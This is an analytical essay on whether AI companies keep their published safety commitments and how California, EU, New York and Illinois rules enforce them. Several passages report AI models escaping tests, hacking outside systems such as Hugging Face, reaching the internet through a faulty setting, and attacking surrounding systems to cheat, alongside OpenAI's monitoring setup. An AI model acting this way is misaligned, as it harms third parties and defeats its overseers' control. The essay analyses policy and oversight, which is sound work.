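In 2026 Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic took two steps that the policy did not require. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and for several weeks it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It announced both steps in August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

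A longer delay followed. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

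Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. Anthropic has paused more since it dropped its promise than it is known to have done while the promise was in force. One explanation is that its leaders care about the result and would have paused with or without a published commitment. They may also have found it easier to stop on their own terms than to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

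Neither explanation settles what the company would do if a pause threatened its position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can slow down a little and stay ahead. Delaying would be harder if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic, and version 3.4 contains no promise to delay in that situation.

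In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause in AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is a kind of pause commitment, but it has no threshold or test, and only Anthropic, which would lose out by stopping, can trigger it.

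In the same essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all these voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can end any of them without breaking its word. He also argues that self-regulation is not enough and that regulators should be able to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

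## OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI: commitments and conduct

OpenAI stopped much of its most advanced training twice in 2026, although its published rules only partly required it to. In 2023, it promised its safety researchers a large share of its computing power, which they reportedly never received. Google, xAI and Meta have each withdrawn, delayed or loosened at least one published promise.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

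On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", its word for keeping AI systems much more capable than people under human control. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems, and OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. Compute, or computing power, in practice means time on specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

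The pledge specified an amount and a period, but it was still ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips when it made the pledge, it could have meant giving the team 2,000 of them for all four years, or spreading the 20 percent over the four years, which would be 500 chips at a time. The words "to date" also fixed the amount at its 2023 level, so if OpenAI later had 100,000 chips, even 2,000 would be only 2 percent of them. This promise would have become easier to keep every year, unlike a pause commitment.

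The commitment failed early. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's signed statement is consistent with the anonymous sources' account, though they may have grievances. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing figures.

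OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. That purpose is much broader, since the filters on a consumer chatbot could count as a safety effort. Based on the available reports, OpenAI missed the target and then weakened it, and outsiders can't check the new version without knowing what the company counts as safety.

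### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Zhu traced 41 commitments from the first version to the second and found that OpenAI had weakened, removed or relocated 30 of them and strengthened two. The new version still includes a pause commitment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must be in place even while OpenAI is developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal. OpenAI had not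 yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the new structure is more sensible than the old one, but that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

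The 2025 version also introduced a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are stronger. These conditions are much stricter than the footnote in Anthropic's policy. The duty to announce the change is especially useful because outsiders could catch OpenAI breaking it.

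But the clause also applies when a rival has built a high-risk system without releasing it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, described the clause as applying when a rival "releases" such a system, but the framework itself says "develop or release". Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because the framework tells OpenAI's internal safety group to consider the risk already created by other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it has considered this. It did not invoke the clause in either of its two long accounts of its next model's delay, in August and September 2026.

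### Hugging Face and Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

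OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its security.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face hack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

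Development of Astra slowed but did not stop. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether it had by then specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. It had imposed stricter rules on Astra, but the framework doesn't define what counts as specifying a standard or require OpenAI to publish one, so outsiders can't determine whether it kept the promise.

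On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports this conclusion and the company's judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, limiting the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI supported that judgement with its own tests. In one, the researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra never did. It also refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol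 for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. These are large improvements, but half of Sol's rate is still well above zero, and users who want to attack a system can try more than once.

### What restraint cost

In its August account, OpenAI says the new security measures "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives a figure only for monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model is doing. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

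OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a model needs 1,000 chips to work through its training tasks, the monitoring needs roughly another 200. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the company doesn't monitor everything its chips do. The figure also doesn't show that OpenAI has now kept its 2023 promise. That promise was to give research a fifth of a fixed stock of computing power, whereas the monitoring uses additional computing power whenever the monitored models run.

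OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account, says this followed an incident on 20 September in which a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

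OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. It has meanwhile introduced other models in the GPT-6.1 series, so it still had new products to sell.

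By early December OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind all leading developers. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian report on the proposal, says OpenAI wants each developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. The company added that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. It has an obvious reason to emphasise this, but 11 days without training its best models must have set it back somewhat.

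### Whether the framework caused the pauses

Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. The sequence of events suggests that the framework had less to do with the slowdown than he implied.

| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What prompted it | What the framework required |
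|---|---|---|
| Stopped models from running code and using online tools in research clusters, July | Hugging Face hack | A review of safeguards that had failed, but no pause |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face hack | No stated pause |
| Tightened security and monitoring for Astra from 7 August | Finding that Astra might be Critical | Safeguards during development |
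| Delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both | Safeguards during development, if the model was likely to be Critical |
| Halted training and testing for 11 days, September | Model in training reached the internet | No stated pause |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Safeguards against a model that acts outside its instructions |

The two broadest stops both followed an incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* links the two-week pause to the hack and Astra's additional safeguards to the framework. OpenAI might have slowed Astra down without a framework, since it had just seen a less capable model hack another company. But the framework defined Critical and listed what to do when a model met that definition, and OpenAI applied it within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out that Astra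 met the threshold.

The July hack also exposed a gap in the framework, which focuses on what a model can do and when the company may release it. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every test in which a model could use tools. It now believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the hack. Its researchers were therefore using a less protected system than its customers were, even though they were working with models whose behaviour is less well understood and which need stronger safeguards.

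OpenAI had other reasons for restraint too. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might worry more about another hack than about a two-week delay. But it acted without assurance that its closest rival would do the same. Axios notes that a few days earlier Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. In September, OpenAI also said it would match Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

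### The missing rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. This was an expectation rather than a firm promise, but it had a clear deadline, which OpenAI missed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after it said Astra might be Critical. OpenAI then released Astra under the old version.

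OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. Its *Safety* page lists nine announcements between 7 October and 9 November, including a revised guide to how its models should behave, but no new framework. In the meantime, the company has begun requiring safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and training its most advanced models without live internet access.

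The delay matters because the published framework still contains no Critical standard. OpenAI privately decided what Astra needed and then judged that Astra had it, in less than four weeks. The result may have been reasonable, but readers still can't find out what OpenAI will require of its next Critical model. The framework contains only the old instruction to halt until a standard is specified.

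In May 2026, OpenAI also published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The promise had no deadline or test score to meet, and Google could keep it indefinitely by turning down work.

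Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no prohibited uses.

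This only just counts as an open reversal. Google announced new principles and gave reasons that clearly bear on military work, but did not say that it had removed the bans. Its main reason was also partly foreseeable in 2018, when American and Chinese companies were already competing over AI and the Pentagon was already a willing customer. The biggest change since then was that the technology had become more useful to armies, so Google would lose more business by refusing military work.

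Like Google, OpenAI loosened its restrictions on military use. In January 2024 it deleted a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index notes that the armed forces increasingly use commercial AI from companies that once broadly prohibited such work. When several competitors drop the same restriction, each has less to fear from customers and staff who object, because the companies they could move to have dropped it too.

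### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish a report, including safety test results, on each significant new model it publicly released. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later, on 16 April. Critics complained that it was short and contained little about severe dangers.

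Google told TechCrunch that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Sixty British politicians rejected that explanation in an open letter in August, accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google met the promise late if it applied from the day the public could use the model, but early if it applied only from general availability. The White House text did not define "release", so a company can largely choose its own deadline by calling a release experimental.

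Google DeepMind's record on its safety framework is also mixed. Zhu found that the company weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments and strengthened 7 in version 3.0, then weakened, removed or relocated 6 and strengthened 10 in version 3.1.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among those that agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. On 10 February it published a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, and said it would release a revised version within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May without a new version or a public explanation. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, drew attention to the silence.

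xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. In July, it had released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety tests. Because of the delay, outsiders had no finished policy against which to judge the company's most important release of the year.

xAI has published no changelog for any of its revisions. The first row of the table shows small edits that it made to the draft within ten days.

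| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 43 | 23 | 22 |

By Zhu's count, xAI made 88 material changes in 16 months and described none of them. The December 2025 version was mostly an improvement. A wish to hide bad news can't fully explain xAI's silence, because the company also got no credit for its 23 strengthened commitments from anyone who didn't compare the texts. It may have given the document little attention. In the Future of Life Institute's ranking, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in July 2026.

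### Meta's larger framework

In Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, the rule for a model that could provide significant help with a catastrophic attack was "Do not release." The 2026 version permits release of such a model if Meta has put sufficient safeguards in place.

Otherwise Meta mostly added to its framework. According to Zhu, Meta strengthened 13 of the earlier version's 49 commitments, weakened, removed or relocated 11, left 25 materially unchanged and added 57 new ones, roughly doubling the total. Meta fully identified 27 of the 81 material changes in its changelog and omitted 34. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking that July.

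The old ban on release may have been more useful than dozens of new procedures, but the argument for changing it is fair. Meta built its reputation by publishing the weights of its models, which lets anyone remove the safeguards, so a flat ban made sense. If Meta keeps the weights to itself, filters and monitoring can reduce the danger, as other developers assume. But Meta could have kept the ban for models whose weights it publishes. Anyone could understand the old rule, while the new one requires outsiders to trust Meta's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient.

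### Which promises failed

The table covers promises about resources, deadlines, prohibited uses, and the conditions for developing or releasing a model. These promises attracted attention partly because something went wrong, so the table can't be used to estimate how often AI developers break promises.

| Promise | Kind | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for superalignment, 2023 | Resources | Missed, by several accounts, then weakened |
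| xAI: finished framework by May 2025 | Deadline | Met late, in August |
| Google: a report on each significant new model, 2023 | Deadline | Met late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or on time if the release was only a trial |
| OpenAI: new framework before any Critical model, 2025 | Deadline | Missed |
| Google: no weapons or unlawful surveillance, 2018 | Prohibited uses | Openly reversed in 2025 |
| Meta: no release of high-risk models, 2025 | Release condition | Weakened in 2026 |
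| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level, 2025 | Development condition | Partly kept, and perhaps fully |

Companies did fairly well at meeting deadlines for documents. A document takes little work to write, and anyone can see that it is missing, so a company gains little by never producing it. OpenAI's rewrite is the exception so far, and it is also the hardest of the three documents to write, because OpenAI has to commit to rules for models it is already building and selling.

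Google's ban on weapons lasted six and a half years, longer than any AI developer's pause commitment has. It was easy to understand, and employees had fought for it. But as demand from the armed forces grew, keeping the ban meant giving up more business, and Google's only options were to turn down the contracts or drop the promise.

The superalignment pledge was the least visible of these commitments. OpenAI could not use the safety team's chips for its products, and no customer or regulator could see how it divided them. The shortfall became public only after the team's leaders had left. Publishing the team's share each quarter would have revealed the shortfall within months, probably at little commercial risk, since a percentage doesn't reveal how many chips a company has.

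The conditions on developing and releasing models are the most important of these promises and the hardest to judge. Meta is not publicly known to have stopped a release under its condition before relaxing it, so nobody can tell whether Meta would have kept it. OpenAI's condition took effect while the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face hack, when stopping was unusually easy to justify to staff and investors. A better test would be a model that crosses a threshold when there has been no recent incident and a rival is about to release a better model.

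## Legal evidence: when a published commitment binds

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer can still change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union, New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules, and an older American law against deceiving consumers may cover some promises that the newer rules don't.

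### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased model weights, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. SB 53 does not require a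 pause commitment or any particular test, but a company that includes either in its framework must comply with it.

The 30-day rule applies to a "material modification", which SB 53 doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a single commitment, whereas the statute refers to a modification of the framework. A company could therefore argue that weakening one test in a long document isn't material.

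Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply when a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its framework. For a company just large enough to face these penalties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It is unclear how to count violations, so a company that skips a promised test on ten models may have committed one violation or ten.

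SB 53 was stricter before it passed. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier version described by the California State Assembly would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Without audits, the attorney general will probably depend on insiders to report violations. The law protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they do so, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue an employer that retaliates.

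### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) records. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code creates no legal obligations of its own.

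A signatory that breaks its framework therefore gives the Commission a reason to ask whether it is meeting its duties under the AI Act, but it has not automatically broken the law. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

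The code also requires signatories to keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed the framework and record every lapse and the reasons for it. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached so far. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could use that estimate to see that an expensive commitment is about to take effect.

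The public is entitled to much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks only "as necessary".

### A weakened promise on 1 March

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a full set of tests for biological weapons risk on every new model before release. On 1 March 2027, the company limits the promise to new models that it judges "significantly more capable" than the last.

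| | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What it must produce | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework, with a changelog saying how and why it changed, a version number and a date |
| Who must receive it | The public, on the company's website | The AI Office, unredacted |
| Deadline | 31 March | 8 March, five business days later |

The European deadline runs from the day the update is "confirmed", and each company describes in its framework how it decides that. The dates above assume the company confirms the change on 1 March.

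Now suppose the company releases a modest upgrade on 15 March without the tests. This would have violated SB 53 if the old promise were still in place, but because the company changed the promise first, it may not have broken the law, even though the public might not see the new wording for another 16 days. SB 53 does not settle whether the old text still binds the company in the meantime. When it releases the model, the company must publish a report summarising any catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework, so an attentive reader might notice that the biological tests are missing.

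In Europe, the change itself might be a problem, because the AI Office could ask whether a framework with fewer tests is still state of the art and whether the company has properly assessed the upgrade. The company could answer that its assessment of the previous model still applies, and the code allows this if it is true.

Neither set of rules requires the company to wait before weakening a commitment. American railways had to persuade Congress to extend their deadline for installing train protection, whereas an AI developer can revise its own commitment and explain the change afterwards.

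### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies most of California's rules, including the 30 days, but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. That wording should make it harder to satisfy the law with generalities. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the earlier version set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

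The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. The office could, for instance, require companies to send it their frameworks, which California does not require. The regulator has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

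Illinois has gone further with a law signed on 6 July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent audits. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety and have no financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied or materially deviated, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties are the same as in New York.

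Unlike researchers who had only public documents, these auditors should be able to check what happens inside the company. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the state receives only the redacted copy. An auditor can also do little about an undemanding framework, just as outside certifiers could do little about Responsible Care's undemanding code.

The state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and thinks they could target the California and New York acts.

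### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53, but there has been at least one public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the nonprofit that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model working against its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

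OpenAI may well have been right about what it meant, but the dispute suggests that ambiguity would help a company defend itself in a case. The attorney general would have to prove that the company broke a promise it had worded itself.

The European Commission could not use its enforcement powers over these models until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The lack of penalties so far is therefore weak evidence about how strictly any of these governments will enforce their rules.

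### Broken promises as deception

American regulators punished companies for breaking voluntary promises long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it has used this power to enforce privacy policies since the late 1990s. Most companies were not legally required to publish a privacy policy, but a company that published one and ignored it could be deceiving its customers.

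The closest precedent is the FTC's 2004 decision on Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting that information, including the ages and sex of customers' children, to marketers. Two months later it rewrote the policy to permit this, and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one.

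The FTC alleged that Gateway's original promise became false when the company started renting the data, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to people who had handed over their information under the old one. It also objected that Gateway had said it would tell customers about changes to the policy but had merely posted the new text. Gateway settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. It agreed to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and not to make such changes retroactively without consent.

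To treat a broken safety promise in the same way, the FTC would have to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead, that reasonable customers would have understood the claim as the FTC does, and that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. It would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A firm statement such as "we test every model before release" could meet the first requirement if the company had skipped the tests, but "we would strongly consider pausing" probably could not. An escape clause complicates the question, though the FTC does not generally accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline. That position would have been relevant if Anthropic had ever relied on the escape clause in the footnote of its old policy.

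Materiality is harder to prove. Gateway's customers cared what happened to their own children's details, but a chatbot subscriber may never have heard of the developer's pause commitment, and most of the people a pause protects are not the developer's customers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company could try to rebut that presumption. A large business that chose a supplier partly for its safety policy would be a better witness than an ordinary subscriber.

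Gateway also doesn't help much when a company withdraws a promise about the future. The practice was unfair because it changed the terms for information that customers had already handed over and could not take back, whereas a customer who dislikes a new safety framework can stop paying. A deception case looks weak too, because Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment openly and, by its own account, had never broken it.

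Penalties for a first offence are also usually small, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for simple deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

SB 53 removes several of these obstacles. Failing to follow the framework violates the law, so California does not have to show that a customer was misled. The law also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

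The FTC may yet apply the older law to AI developers. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law.

### The White House accord

The day before, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

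A signatory that never appoints an auditor would face no penalty under the accord. But if it told the public it had, it could be making a false statement under SB 53 or deceiving its customers. Companies can avoid this risk by saying little about what they have done, which would also make the accord harder to monitor.

Trump said he would choose somebody to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Nobody pressed companies to report on their progress after the White House commitments of 2023. A new office could do so, but it would need a law before it could punish them.

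### Fewer promises, or narrower ones

The main objection to enforcing safety frameworks is that companies will promise less. A company could also keep its ambitious public policy as a voluntary document and write a second, less ambitious one for the regulator.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory obligations. The first version dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. If this is the only framework that counts under California law, Anthropic can break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the duty to comply.

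The framework Anthropic publishes to satisfy SB 53 may not be the only one the law requires it to follow. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general could argue that a company can't choose which of its protocols the law covers. Anthropic could answer that a company must comply only with the framework it publishes to satisfy the law. No court has decided the point. The law's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to what Anthropic says about either document.

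The Compliance Framework only partly supports the objection. Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the Compliance Framework. Those commitments probably gained legal force, contrary to the objection's prediction. They also became harder to find, because Anthropic did not mention their new location in its account of the rewrite. Anthropic also went beyond California's requirements by promising a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of a material update.

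The pause commitment disappeared less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and that timing fits the objection better. But Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the commitment and had already loosened it in 2024, before the law existed. OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, and its Preparedness Framework still includes a promise to halt development. These cases are too few to show how much the law changed what either company was willing to promise.

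Requiring a framework prevents companies from avoiding commitments by publishing nothing, but they can still avoid them by being vague. Regulators can limit vagueness by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU code partly does, or by asking for detail, as New York will. California's approach is the most vulnerable because the company decides how much to promise on every subject.

### A duty to list every change

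Zhu proposes a smaller reform. A developer that revises its framework would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change made it stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. In the example of 1 March, the company would have to say that it no longer promises to test every model, rather than just that it had "updated its approach to testing".

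Current law lets developers explain changes to their frameworks in fairly general terms. A justification gives the reason a company changed its framework, and a European changelog must describe both how and why it changed, but neither has to address each commitment separately. Developers' accounts leave about two-thirds of material changes unclear.

The duty would take little work, since a company that has just rewritten a document can produce a marked-up copy in minutes. Sorting the important changes from the trivial ones takes longer, but a careful company should do that anyway before approving the revision. The duty would also make outside audits more useful. An auditor who has only the current text judges the company against that text, however much earlier revisions weakened it. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company complied with a promise it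 had greatly weakened the month before.

The company would decide what is material, at least at first, and it could hide one serious weakening among eighty trivial edits. Zhu acknowledges that companies might comply in form alone. The list should therefore put weakened and removed commitments first and include commitments moved to another document. Readers also need the old text. Anthropic's Compliance Framework has a detailed changelog for four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the hosting site, so outsiders can't check whether the changelog is complete.

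A company might also respond by writing vaguer commitments, because it would have less to list when they change. This objection has less force here than it did earlier, because the duty would penalise a company for hiding a change, not for making one. A company that intends to be open about its revisions therefore has little reason to promise less.

New York may be able to introduce such a duty without another vote of the legislature, because its new office can require companies to publish more information that helps safety and transparency. In Europe, the AI Office already receives every version from the companies that signed the code, so it could compare the versions itself. Either step would let customers, employees and rivals find out within weeks which promise a developer had weakened, though neither would stop the developer from weakening it.
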